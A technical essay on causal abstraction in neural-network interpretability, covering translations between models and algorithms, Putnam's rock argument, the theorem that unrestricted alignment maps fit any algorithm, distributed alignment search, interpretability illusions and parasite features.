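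*Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* identifies the diagrams that can stand for a given network under interventions. Starting from the network's own diagram, we can merge two nodes, or delete a node and connect everything that feeds it to everything it feeds. We can delete a node only if it feeds at most one other node. In the hand-built network, each *k* unit feeds only the output, so we can delete all four. The rule matters most when chance is involved. If we delete a random event that affects both *A* and *B*, the diagram no longer explains why they vary together.

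The same paper shows that translations do not work in every case. If two concepts lie along perpendicular directions in a two-dimensional layer, we can rotate the layer's coordinates and set each concept separately. But if the layer holds three concepts, we cannot set all three independently, because there are only two dimensions. Since no invertible change of coordinates can give each concept its own variable, the framework has to use a looser kind of map.

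For Lorenz and Tull, what an abstraction must preserve depends on a list of "queries", the questions we want to ask of both models. A query might be "what is the output for this input if *B*₁ takes this value?" If the list contains only questions about ordinary inputs and outputs, a table of inputs and outputs is a good abstraction. Questions about setting *B*₁ and *B*₂ make the requirement stricter. Writing down the queries in advance therefore fixes the relations to be preserved before we look for a map.

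Exact transformations translate each specific intervention on the network into one on the algorithm. Lorenz and Tull also argue that it is more fundamental to start with a general operation on the algorithm, such as "set *B*₁", and then specify which part of the network to set.

Lorenz and Tull also define a stronger kind of abstraction, which must preserve mechanisms as well as answers to queries. Each mechanism in the algorithm must correspond to a particular arrangement of mechanisms in the network. The hand-built network meets this condition for the activations that its inputs can produce. Its units *h*₁ and *h*₂ compare the first pair, *h*₃ and *h*₄ compare the second, and the later units compare the results. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* equates its definition with constructive abstraction. Lorenz and Tull disagree. They hold that the definition needs a correction, and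 that the corrected version amounts to their stronger kind.

Neither account specifies which queries to ask or how complicated a translation may be. Lorenz and Tull write that there is no consensus on which notion of abstraction suits which situation.

### What it takes to implement a computation

Geiger, Harding and Icard use these definitions to say what makes it true that a brain or a machine carries out a particular computation, an old question in the philosophy of mind. On their account, which they call "Implementation as Abstraction-Under-Translation", a system implements a computation if and only if the computation is a constructive abstraction of the system after some suitable translation. The philosopher Jerry Fodor's slogan "no computation without representation" expresses a further requirement, which they treat as a possible limit on which operations on the system we may use.

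The principle relates two causal models, so it applies to a physical system only after someone has described that system as a causal model. This is a large step for a brain, much like the step from an experiment to Suppes's models of data, but a small one for a neural network.

The principle can rule out explanations. No change of coordinates can separate identical activations, so the toy network that doesn't count cannot implement the switch-counting recipe in its hidden layer.

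Whether a system counts as implementing an algorithm under this principle depends on which translations are suitable. The network trained on hierarchical equality does not implement the three-step algorithm if we allow no translations, but it does if we allow rotations. If we allow any invertible change of variables, the circuit that never compares the last two inputs also implements the algorithm.

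Geiger, Harding and Icard are inclined to accept even that last case, because the translation gives a researcher complete control over the circuit in the algorithm's terms. Every question of the form "what would happen if *B*₁ were different?" has a correct answer, and the researcher can make the change it describes. But they add that a true claim about implementation need not explain much. They are right to be cautious, because if any translation is allowed, almost any network that gives the right outputs implements every algorithm for its task.

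## With no limit on the map, any algorithm fits

In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that a rock carries out every simple computation. He was arguing against the view that anything running the right program has a mind, because that view would then imply that a rock has a mind too. Philosophers have since found ways to resist the conclusion for rocks, but a stronger version of the argument applies to neural networks.

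### Putnam's rock

Putnam's simple computations are finite-state automata. An automaton of this kind has a fixed list of states and a rule for which state follows which. Suppose it has two states, A and B, and alternates between them. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out Putnam's proof, which goes roughly as follows:

1. Watch a rock from 12:00 to 12:07. Its exact physical state never repeats, because radiation and gravity from its surroundings keep changing it.
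2. Group the exact states by the minute in which they occur. This gives seven groups.
3. Let A be "in the first, third, fifth or seventh group" and B be "in the second, fourth or sixth group".
4. The rock has now gone through the states ABABABA, as the automaton requires.

We could do the same with any other automaton of this kind. The proof assumes that a system implements an automaton whenever some map from physical states to the automaton's states preserves the transitions. *Computation in Context* (2024) calls this assumption attractive at first sight, partly because philosophers already understand structure-preserving maps.

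Some critics object to the artificial groups in step 3. Chalmers doubts that anyone can draw an objective line between natural and unnatural states, and objects instead that the rock lacks the right counterfactual behaviour. An automaton's rule specifies what would follow each state, however the system reached it. The rock happened to go from A to B, but in slightly different surroundings it might have ended up in neither. Putnam's mapping also covers only a single run of the automaton, so if the automaton has states it doesn't visit on that run, nothing in the rock corresponds to them.

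Chalmers then shows that this demand is easy to meet. Suppose a system contains a clock, which steps through a series of states whatever happens around it, and a dial, which stays wherever somebody sets it. Each dial setting gives a separate, reliable series of states, and we can map those states onto the states of any automaton that takes no input.

Automata with inputs are harder to match, because their next state also depends on the input. But Chalmers finds that the system needs only a dial and an "input memory", a part that ends up in a different state for every possible series of inputs. If the system also gives the right outputs, it implements every automaton with those outputs. The map assigns the state that the automaton would be in after the inputs recorded in the memory. For example, if a device that always outputs 0 is given a dial and an input memory, it implements an automaton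 that checks whether each number it receives is prime and then outputs 0 either way.

Chalmers finds this result counterintuitive and avoids it by requiring the system to have parts. He uses a "combinatorial-state automaton", whose states are lists of components that can vary independently. A system implements the automaton only if each component has its own physical region and the regions affect one another as the automaton's rules require. Chalmers argues that very few systems meet this condition for a complex automaton. Shagrir (2012), in *Computation, implementation, cognition*, replies that theories designed to avoid Putnam's conclusion are still consistent with a weaker version of it.

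### When the translation does the computing

Causal abstraction seems to include what Chalmers asked for. It compares the effects of interventions, so the algorithm has to match what the network would do under those interventions as well as what it actually does. It also assigns each variable of the algorithm its own group of units.

But once researchers change a trained network's coordinates, the algorithm's variables correspond to groups of new coordinates instead of separate regions of the network. Requiring separate regions would rule out even the rotation that fitted the three-step algorithm to a network trained on hierarchical equality. Without that requirement, we need some other limit on the change of coordinates.

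The circuit that Geiger, Harding and Icard translate into the three-step algorithm is the smallest example of what can go wrong. As before, *B*₁ is *D*₁ (are the first two inputs equal?), and *B*₂ is 1 if *D*₁ agrees with *D*₂ (the final answer, computed in one step). Here is what happens when we swap *B*₁ from one run into another, writing 1 for "same" or "yes":

| Run | *B*₁ | *B*₂ | *D*₁ | *D*₂ (copied to output) |
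|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base: 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Source: 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Base with the source's *B*₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The output changes to "yes", as the algorithm predicts. But the algorithm's last step is to compare *B*₁ with *B*₂, and the circuit compares nothing after *D*₂. We made the comparison ourselves when we translated the new values of *B*₁ and *B*₂ back into *D*₁ and *D*₂. By contrast, in the earlier example of a network that stores two inputs rotated by 20 degrees, the output unit still has to add up the inputs after the swap, so the network itself carries out the algorithm's last step.

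### A theorem about networks

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this kind of translation is available almost everywhere. If we put no limit on the alignment map, any algorithm for a task fits any network that meets five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, which means that we could list them as first, second, third and so on. This is true of texts and of digital images of a given size.
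2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
3. From every layer, each possible output is reachable: some setting of the layer's activations leads to it, without a tie.
4. The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables a unit of its own, in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in every layer.
5. The network solves the task.

An alignment map then exists under which the network gives the same output as the algorithm after every interchange intervention, including those that copy activations from a run in which the researcher had already made a swap.

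The second assumption is fairly realistic for language models. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers, the type of network behind most of them, satisfy it with probability 1 when their weights are random and their activations have unlimited precision. But smaller networks can fail it. The toy network that counts switches has the same hidden-layer activations for 01 and 10, so no map can fit it to an algorithm that stores the first switch's state in that layer.

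A slightly different network shows how the proof works. Its two hidden units copy the two switches, and its later layers give "yes" if the two activations differ by more than a half. It therefore reports whether exactly one switch is on. We replace its two activations with two new coordinates, each of which numbers the inputs from 1 to 4:

00 → (1, 1)
01 → (2, 2)
10 → (3, 3)
11 → (4, 4)

Either coordinate now identifies the input. This depends on the second assumption, because two inputs with the same activations would share a number. We use the first coordinate for the algorithm's variable, and read it by looking up the value the algorithm would give that variable on that input. The second, spare coordinate records the input for the algorithm's remaining steps. The hidden layer serves as one of Chalmers's input memories.

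Now take two algorithms that both solve the task:

- *P* records whether the first switch is on. The answer is "yes" if *P* differs from the second switch.
- *Q* records whether both switches are on. The answer is "yes" if at least one switch is on and *Q* is false.

Suppose the base is 00 and the source is 11. Swapping the first coordinate gives (4, 1), which no input produces, so we are free to decide which activations it stands for. Under the algorithm with *P*, the answer should now be "yes", because *P* is true and the second switch is off, so we let (4, 1) stand for the activations 6 and 0, which make the network give "yes". Under the algorithm with *Q*, the answer should be "no", because neither switch is on, so we let (4, 1) stand for 6 and 6, which make the network give "no". We can choose activations in the same way for all twelve mixed pairs like this one. This step depends on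 the third assumption, because we can only choose activations that give the right answer if such activations exist.

With infinitely many inputs, we also have to show that unused activations won't run out. Sutter and colleagues show that only countably many activations ever arise, even after swaps. A network's output changes continuously with its activations, so if an activation gives an output without a tie, so does every activation in a small region around it. Each such region contains uncountably many activations, so some are always unused. The proof goes through the network one layer at a time, then extends each map to the remaining activations so that it is invertible.

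To construct the map, we have to work out the algorithm's answer to every possible swap in advance and choose activations that produce it. The network's outputs later match the algorithm's, but this is no evidence that the network was already using the algorithm.

### Maps that researchers can train

The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists. To see whether they could find one in practice, Sutter and colleagues used as the alignment map a reversible network, whose computation can run exactly backwards. They kept the network under study fixed and trained the map until swaps gave the outputs the algorithm predicted. They then measured IIA on swaps they had not used in training.

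Their first task was hierarchical equality, with random lists of numbers in place of shapes. The network had three layers of 16 units and, once trained, solved the task more than 99% of the time. The reversible map fitted the three-step algorithm to every layer almost perfectly. It also fitted an algorithm that checks only the first pair separately. More surprisingly, the three-step algorithm reached an IIA of over 80% on a network with random weights, where guessing would score about 50%. (The inputs vary continuously in this experiment, so they don't meet the theorem's first assumption.)

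A third algorithm, which copies the first input into a variable, stayed at about 50%. To find out why, Sutter and colleagues sampled 1.28 million inputs. No two had the same activations, so the network had not merged them, but it had moved some very close together. In the third layer, the closest two inputs with the same answers to both equality questions were about 0.0003 apart, compared with 0.015 for the closest two with different answers. The map could fit 1,000 training swaps with an IIA above 99%, but never got above 55% on 1.28 million. They conclude that their map was probably too small to learn such a complicated function.

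The other main experiment used Pythia, a family of language models with public snapshots from throughout their training, on a task called indirect object identification. A typical prompt introduces Juana and Kristi and then continues "Kristi gave it to". The right completion is "Juana". The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second, and it outputs the other person's name.

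Sutter and colleagues tested models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, swapping activations in the middle layer. Only the two larger models learned the task, yet the algorithm fitted untrained models of all four sizes perfectly. It also fitted the two smaller models after full training, though less accurately.

The theorem doesn't predict these results, because it assumes that the network solves the task. But its proof needs that assumption only for ordinary runs, in which nothing is swapped, and this suggests an explanation. After a swap, the map determines the activations, and it can produce ones that give the right name even if the model would have got both original prompts wrong. IIA counts only runs with swaps, so it doesn't reveal the model's failure on ordinary prompts. The strict definition of causal abstraction also covers ordinary runs, so it would reject these models.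 Researchers can catch such cases by reporting ordinary accuracy next to IIA.

That check does not help when two rival algorithms both solve the task. Sutter and colleagues tested this with a task that has three pairs of inputs. The answer is "yes" if the middle pair matches and at least one of the outer pairs matches. One algorithm checks whether the first and middle pairs both match and whether the middle and last pairs both match, then answers "yes" if either check succeeds. The other checks whether the middle pair matches and whether at least one outer pair matches, then answers "yes" if both checks succeed.

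The researchers trained one network to store the first algorithm's intermediate results in its second layer, and another to store the second algorithm's. When the alignment map was restricted to linear functions, the wrong algorithm scored only about 75% on the first network and 65% on the second. With the reversible map, both algorithms fitted both networks perfectly or almost perfectly. This is the most damaging of the experiments because the researchers knew which algorithm they had trained each network to use, and they could no longer use IIA to tell it from the other one.

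### New inputs and control

Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as a form of extreme overfitting. The theorem does not guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from limited data, or that a learned map would work on new inputs. In the main Pythia experiment, the test sentences were new but reused names from the training sentences. When the researchers used different names for training and testing, they could no longer fit the algorithm to an untrained model with 410 million parameters, but the algorithm still fitted the trained model perfectly.

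So testing on new inputs can expose some bad fits, but not all. The random network in the equality experiment scored over 80% on new lists of numbers, and the rival algorithms for the three-pair task both passed on new inputs. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest that we might be reluctant to accept these maps as good explanations because they are hard to find. But in these experiments, maps were hard to find mainly for the algorithm that copies the first input. The researchers found a map that worked in most of the other cases.

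Geiger, Harding and Icard also offer a more positive reading of the theorem. They compare it to results such as Conant and Ashby's 1970 result that anything that regulates a system well must be a model of that system. People usually welcome such results because they let us infer something about a system's insides from its success alone. Similarly, the theorem guarantees that if a network solves a task, we can control it in the terms of any algorithm for that task. For example, we can change the variable "the first two shapes are the same" and leave the algorithm's other variables as they were. On the philosopher James Woodward's account of causal explanation, this sort of control is what makes an explanation good.

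The researcher does control the network, but much of that control can come from the map. With a trained map, a researcher can make an untrained Pythia model produce the right name, which the model cannot do alone. The theorem also guarantees the same control for every algorithm that solves the task, so it is no reason to prefer one of them. Geiger, Harding and Icard add that the necessary changes to the network may be too complicated for anyone to make, or even to calculate.

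### How far the comparison with Newman goes

The theorem resembles Max Newman's objection that any collection with enough members can have any structure we like. In both cases, a free choice guarantees the fit. We chose which pairs of objects in the drawer the relation held for, and an unlimited alignment map lets us choose which activations each swap produces. We also learn little from the existence of a map in either case. For the drawer, we learned only that it held at least four objects. A network that meets the five assumptions is large enough, solves the task, keeps its inputs distinct and can reach every output, but these properties are equally compatible with every algorithm for the task.

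The comparison breaks down because we cannot choose everything about a network. We choose which activations to put into a layer, but the network determines the resulting output. It also determines which inputs it merges, and that merging can rule out an algorithm, as the switch-counting network shows, whereas nothing about the objects in the drawer could rule out a structure of the right size.

Finding the map also takes work, whereas anyone can write down Newman's list of pairs, and the amount of work may be evidence about the network. The 410-million-parameter Pythia model began to learn the task around step 3,000 of training. An eight-layer reversible map fitted the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage, including before training began. By late in training, a one-layer map was enough. One possible conclusion is that training had brought the network closer to the algorithm, and that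 we should therefore prefer explanations that need only a simple map.

Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to weigh a map's simplicity against its accuracy. If we allow only simple maps, we may miss information that a network stores in a complicated form, but with complicated maps, a high IIA may reflect what the map has learned rather than what the network does. This is the dilemma in their paper's title. Researchers faced the same problem with probes, which are small models trained to read a variable from a network's activations. A complex probe may memorise the answers instead of finding information that the network uses. Some researchers measured how much a probe could memorise, and others plotted its accuracy against its complexity, but they never agreed on how complex a probe should be.

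## What restricting the map to linear ones achieves

Almost any algorithm fits a network if researchers may change the network's coordinates however they like, so most researchers allow only linear changes, which can rotate and stretch the space of activations but not bend it. Sutter and colleagues note that the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this restriction. Researchers adopt it because of the linear representation hypothesis, the hypothesis that networks encode features, such as whether a noun is plural, as directions in the space of activations or as subspaces made up of a few directions.

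A layer's activations can be treated as a point *h* in a space with one axis per unit. A direction is a vector *v* of length 1, and the point's position along it, *v*·*h*, is a weighted sum of the activations. If the hypothesis holds for plural nouns, then for some *v* this sum is high for plural nouns and low for singular ones, and moving *h* along *v* makes the network continue the text as though the noun were plural. The direction can combine many units, so no single unit has to represent "plural".

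### Distributed alignment search

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) to find such directions. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) classes it as a "what-then-where" method, because researchers first decide which algorithm to look for and then search for its location. The steps are as follows:

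1. Choose an algorithm, one of its variables, a layer of the network, and how many dimensions of that layer the variable may occupy.
2. Start with a random rotation of the layer's activations.
3. Run the network on a base input and a source input. Rotate both sets of activations, copy the chosen coordinates from the source to the base, rotate back, and let the rest of the computation run.
4. Compare the output with what the algorithm gives after the same swap, and adjust the rotation slightly to bring the two closer. The network's own weights stay fixed.
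5. Repeat this for many pairs of inputs, then measure IIA on pairs that played no part in the training.

If the variable occupies one dimension, the swap turns the base activations *h*_b into

*h*_b + (*v*·*h*_s − *v*·*h*_b) *v*,

where *h*_s are the source activations. In the network that stores two inputs rotated by 20 degrees, the right direction for the first input is *v* = (0.94, −0.34). The base 0, 1 lies at 0 along *v* and the source 1, 1 lies at 1, so the swap adds one whole *v* to the base activations. This changes the first stored input and leaves the second alone.

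In the first step, researchers have to guess the number of dimensions or try several values. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced Boundless DAS, which replaces this manual search with a mask learned along with the rotation.

DAS reached an IIA of 100% on hierarchical equality, and again on a language model that Geiger and colleagues had trained to judge whether one sentence entails another when the two differ by a single word. The algorithm for the entailment task has one variable, which records whether the first word entails the second, as "dog" entails "mammal". But the researchers could split the matching subspace into two parts, each of which held the identity of one word, so the subspace contained the two words rather than the relation between them. They could not split the equality variables in this way. So we cannot tell from even a perfect IIA whether a network has computed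 a relation or has only stored what it needs to compute it.

### An algorithm that no linear map can fit

There may be no suitable linear map even when a suitable unrestricted one exists. In the earlier example, a network's two hidden units copy two switches, and its later layers output "yes" if the activations differ by more than a half. Unrestricted maps can match this network both to an algorithm that records whether the first switch is on (*P*) and to one that records whether both are on (*Q*). The algorithm with *Q* outputs "yes" if at least one switch is on and *Q* is false.

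The algorithm with *P* fits without any rotation, because we can simply swap the first unit's activation. To see that the algorithm with *Q* doesn't fit, suppose that some direction *v* stands for *Q*, and consider two swaps:

- With 00 as the base and 11 as the source, the swap adds some multiple of *v*. The algorithm requires "no", because neither switch is on.
- With 11 as the base and 00 as the source, the swap subtracts the same multiple of *v*. The algorithm requires "yes", because both switches are on and *Q* is now false.

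Both bases start with equal activations in the two units, so after the swaps the units differ by the same amount in opposite directions. Because the network responds only to the size of the difference, it must give the same answer both times. Letting *Q* occupy both dimensions doesn't help, because the second swap then turns 11 into 00 and the answer is "no". The same reasoning rules out every other invertible linear map.

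This is why success with a linear map can be informative. The algorithm with *P* could have failed too, so its fit shows that the network keeps the first switch separate in a form its later layers can use. But this network has only two hidden units. A layer of a language model has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and training can search all of them for a direction that happens to work.

### The interpretability illusion

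Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how a swap can succeed along a direction that the network doesn't use. They built such a direction by combining two perpendicular ones. The first, which they call "disconnected", distinguishes between the two prompts but doesn't affect later layers. The second, "dormant" direction could change the output, but it has the same value on both prompts.

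If we write the activations as (disconnected, dormant), suppose prompt A gives (1, 0) and prompt B gives (−1, 0). We then replace B's component along *v* = (1, 1)/√2, the direction halfway between the two axes, with A's. The prompts differ by √2 along *v*, so the swap adds (1, 1) to B's activations and produces (0, 1). The dormant value has gone from 0 to 1, which neither prompt produces, and the output changes as though we had swapped a feature that the network uses. If we instead replaced the whole layer, B's activations would become (1, 0), the dormant value would stay at 0, and the output would not change.

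Makelov and colleagues found a case like this in indirect object identification, the task of completing "Kristi gave it to" with the other person's name. Using DAS, they found a direction in one layer that seemed to encode the order of the names, although earlier researchers had concluded that this layer contributes almost nothing to the task. This kind of layer multiplies its hidden activations by a matrix that sends many directions to zero, so it has many disconnected directions that DAS can exploit. They also used DAS to find a direction for the same information in the residual stream, a running total to which each layer of a transformer adds its results. Further experiments on the mechanism confirmed that the model used this second direction.

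Zhengxuan Wu, Geiger and others replied in 2024. According to the summary in *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), they argued that a genuine feature need not be perpendicular to the directions that have no effect on later layers. Suppose a feature moves the activations from (−1, −1) to (1, 1), and only the second number affects later layers. Then (1, 1)/√2 is still a good direction for the feature, even though part of it has no effect.

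The reply is right that using an ignored direction is not a fault in itself. But that point doesn't defend the constructed example, because there the number that later layers use is the same for both prompts until somebody intervenes.

### Activations that no input produces

The illusion relies on activations that don't arise in ordinary runs. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that many interventions produce such activations. Suppose the natural activations of two units fill a disc of radius 1. If we copy the first unit's activation from (1, 0) into (0, 1), we get (1, 1), which is outside the disc, about 1.41 from its centre. They prove that something similar can happen with any shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the axes. They also tested three popular methods, including Boundless DAS,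 and found that all three moved activations away from the natural ones.

This is often harmless. If the next layer's weights *W* send a vector *u* to zero, then *W*(*h* + *u*) = *Wh*, so adding *u* doesn't change what the layer computes. But it can still change what each individual weight contributes, which could mislead someone studying those contributions. In slides about the work, Grant and colleagues contrast "we have found *a* pathway that does X" with "we have found *the* pathway that does X". A swap that works through a dormant direction can support the first claim but not the second.

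In their example of a harmful case, three units feed a total, and a positive total means "class A". The intervention shifts the activations of class B by the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| Activations fed to the three units | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first kind: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second kind: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
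| B, first kind: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, second kind: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first kind, shifted: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second kind, shifted: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both shifts produce the desired answer. But the first works only through unit 3, which is inactive on every natural input, so it gives no evidence about how the network normally recognises class A.

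Grant and colleagues suggest moving the shifted activations back to the nearest point between natural class A activations. In this example, that point is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) for both shifts, and its total is 0. The correction therefore removes the false success, but it also removes the success that works through unit 1.

They also tried training DAS to match the average natural activations for the values the algorithm expects, instead of matching the output. On a synthetic task, this reduced a measure of the distance between swapped and natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007, and IIA stayed above 99%. They warn that a smaller distance makes hidden pathways less likely but doesn't rule them out.

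Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how readily DAS exploits hidden pathways by planting some in four language models. The pathways do nothing on the test prompts but can become active after a swap. Liu and Chen switched them off to see which successes depended on them. One task was to continue sentences like "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". When the pathways drove later units outside their natural range, they supplied most of the effect in 81–100% of DAS's successes on this task. On subject–verb agreement, the share ranged from 0.2% in GPT-2 to 76% in the largest model, Qwen2.5-7B.

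A swap's distance from natural activations was a poor guide to whether its success was false. On the pronoun task, two common distance measures did worse than guessing, because swaps that worked through a planted pathway tended to land closer than genuine swaps did. Penalizing unnatural activity in later layers worked better. On GPT-2, it cut the share of pronoun successes that relied on planted pathways from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while DAS's success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%.

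The planted pathways don't show whether ordinary networks contain similar pathways that DAS could exploit. In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of the successes of standard methods, including DAS, relied on later units being outside their natural range. The main exception came when Liu and Chen barred DAS from the directions most likely to carry the genuine signal. About 30% of its remaining successes on subject–verb agreement in Qwen2.5-7B then relied on such units. But their check misses many false successes in which each unit looks normal and only the combination is unusual. In the models with planted pathways, it caught at most 2.6% of these, compared with 80–94% of those that drove single units outside their range.

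### Parasite features

*Parasite Features* describes false successes that don't need a dormant direction. It begins with a thought experiment about a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects in number ("the key is", "the keys are"). The experiment adds one neuron to a middle layer, with an activation of −1 for masculine subjects and 1 for feminine ones. The neuron has no outgoing weights, so the model behaves exactly as before. Yet a linear map can now make it seem that the subject's *gender* determines the verb's number, with "man" taking "is" and "woman" taking "are".

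Adding numbers to the example also shows why the kind of linear map matters. Write the activations as (gender neuron, number direction), and suppose the verb is plural when the second value is above 0. "The man" gives (−1, −1) and "the woman" gives (1, −1), since both are singular. If we take the component along the direction halfway between the axes from "woman" and swap it into "man", we add (1, 1) to "man" and get (0, 0), which is on the boundary. No other rotation raises the second value further, so this swap can't make the verb plural under any rotation.

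A general linear map has more freedom, because it can read along one direction *r* and write along another direction *w*:

*h*_b + (*r*·*h*_s − *r*·*h*_b) *w*, with *r*·*w* = 1.

If we read the gender neuron, *r* = (1, 0), and write along *w* = (1, 2), the swap adds (2, 4) and reaches (1, 3), so the verb becomes plural. A rotation has to read and write along the same direction, so it cannot amplify the change like this. It can still make the verb plural if the gender signal is strong enough, for example when the neuron activations are −3 and 3 and swapping along the halfway direction adds (3, 3).

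Sutter and colleagues define the two ingredients precisely:

- A *discriminative direction* for a feature of the input has a threshold δ > 0 such that every input with the feature lies above δ along it, and every other input lies below −δ.
- A *steering direction* for a behaviour has a threshold *s* > 0 such that the network shows the behaviour whenever its activations lie above *s* along it, and the opposite behaviour whenever they lie below −*s*.

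A parasite feature is a variable that a map creates by linking a discriminative direction to a steering direction, although the network uses the two independently. The paper doesn't fully formalize "independently", but it counts the use as independent if the features are unrelated in the training data, as gender and verb number are, or if moving along one direction doesn't affect the boundary on the other.

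They prove that an invertible linear map can create such a variable under fairly mild conditions. The reasoning is short when the directions are perpendicular. Let the map write λ units along the steering direction for each unit it reads.

1. A swap between inputs that differ in the feature reads a difference of more than 2δ. It has to cross the threshold from any starting point, so we need 2δλ > *m* + *s*, where *m* is the farthest that any activation lies along the steering direction.
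2. A swap between inputs that share the feature must not cross the threshold. It reads at most *e*, the spread within a class, so we need *e*λ < *g*, where *g* is the smallest gap between any activation and the threshold.

A suitable λ exists if *g*/*e* > (*m* + *s*)/2δ, which holds when each class is tightly grouped along the discriminative direction. A second theorem, for rotations, has stricter conditions, including δ > *m* + *s*, because a rotation cannot amplify any direction.

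The second step shows only that the output stays the same. That output matches the algorithm's only if the network already gives the algorithm's answers on ordinary inputs. The gender rule fails this requirement because an English model doesn't continue "the woman" with "are", and checking ordinary outputs would reveal this.

The experiments used maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Each map rotated all of a layer's activations and then applied an invertible linear map to two of the new coordinates. The researchers swapped one of those two. They trained maps for the false gender rule on 400 pairs of sentences and tested them on 50 new ones. In the language model Pythia-1b, these maps made gender control the verb's number across many layers, more strongly than rotations did.

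In Qwen2-1.5b, a swap at the best layer raised the odds of the verb form that the false rule requires about 17-fold, compared with 8-fold for a rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, the rotation did just as well, raising the odds about 13-fold, compared with 12-fold for the swap. So restricting the map to rotations is not enough to exclude parasites. For comparison, the increase for genuine number agreement in Pythia-1b was about 74-fold.

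Nobody believes the gender rule, so it could hardly mislead anyone. The second experiment is more worrying because it involves an algorithm that other researchers had proposed as plausible. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy, and under the proposed algorithm it uses a variable for whether to carry a one. If so, replacing the variable's value in 27 + 64 with "no carry" from 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations could not produce this change, but the slightly more flexible maps could.

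Sutter and colleagues then looked for signs that the successful map was a parasite. They moved activations around the plane of the two special coordinates and recorded how the answer changed. Sums with a carry were separated from sums without one along one diagonal, but the answer changed by 10 along the perpendicular diagonal. For genuine number agreement, the two directions lined up. Deleting the plane from the model's activations reduced accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random planes left it at about 99.1%. This is good but not conclusive evidence that the model doesn't need the plane, because models can sometimes compensate for a deleted part.

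The most persuasive result came from maps that used the same information about carrying but were trained to add or subtract *n* instead of 10. For every *n* from 1 to 9, the swaps worked at least 96.6% of the time. Yet carrying a one does not add 7 to the answer in any sensible account of addition. So the success of the map for 10 is not evidence that Llama stores a carry variable, though it may well store one somewhere, perhaps in a non-linear form.

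### Mixing variables and reshaping them

The parasite depends on mixing two variables that the network keeps apart. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, prove a result that implies the concern should be mixing rather than non-linearity. They group the coordinates of a learned representation into blocks. Each block determines the value of one concept, and an intervention sets a whole block at once. Two networks may arrange the same information differently within a block, so the question is which changes of coordinates preserve the concepts' causal meaning.

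They prove that a change of coordinates preserves every constructive abstraction built on the blocks if and only if it changes each block separately and invertibly, and then at most reorders the coordinates. The changes within a block can be arbitrarily non-linear.

Their counterexample has two blocks of one coordinate each, *x*₁ and *x*₂, with values 0 or 1. Replace *x*₁ with a coordinate *y*₁ that is 1 when *x*₁ and *x*₂ differ, and keep *y*₂ = *x*₂. The intervention "set *x*₁ to 0" now becomes "copy *y*₂ into *y*₁", which doesn't set anything to a constant. We also need both new coordinates to recover *x*₁. This is nearly the same change of variables that made a circuit with no comparison of its last two inputs look like the three-step equality algorithm. (A change that mixes blocks has to break at least one abstraction, but it may leave a particular one intact.)

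In a small experiment, Zaghw and colleagues trained autoencoders, networks that encode their input and then reconstruct it, on synthetic data. They edited one concept in a reference autoencoder and transferred the edit to others by matching the blocks. Only four of the ten other autoencoders reconstructed their inputs well enough to use. In those four, the edits worked almost as well as in the reference, with an error of at most 0.012 compared with 0.007.

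The theorem helps us compare networks by showing which differences between them to ignore. But it assumes somebody has already found the right blocks and a correct abstraction, so it would not help us discover that a block is a parasite.

### Non-linear features and limits from linguistics

Linearity can also exclude correct explanations. Sutter and colleagues list a growing number of studies that found networks storing features non-linearly. Examples include recurrent networks that store sequences this way and language models that use trigonometry to add. So when rotations failed to find the carry variable, there were at least two possible reasons: the algorithm might be wrong, or the network might store the variable in a form that no rotation can isolate. More flexible maps would help in the second case, but they would also make parasites easier to find.

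Salhan and Voudouris, in *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose a different kind of limit. They want researchers to consider only subspaces consistent with known rules of a language, and to derive predictions from those rules before intervening. In one of their examples, a Turkish rule turns "n" into "ŋ" (the sound at the end of "sing") before "g", so *sen+ge* becomes *seŋge* but *sen+de* stays *sende*. If a network has an internal feature for this rule, switching it off for *sen+ge* should produce *senge*, and switching it on for *sen+de* should produce *seŋde*.

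These are good predictions because they are specific and a network that had only memorised word forms might not match them. The limit would also exclude the false gender rule, since no rule of English makes a verb's number depend on gender. It is less useful against parasites that resemble an established theory. Children learn to add with the carry algorithm, yet a map fitted that algorithm through directions the model hardly needs. Networks may also use methods no linguist has described, and this limit would lead researchers to overlook them.

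### Which tests linearity passes

Restricting the map to linear ones does best on the test that something other than the desired result must constrain the map. Researchers adopt the restriction before they see the outcome, and it excludes real candidates, such as the algorithm with *Q*. But it passes only partly, because training still selects whichever directions within the linear maps produce the outputs we asked for.

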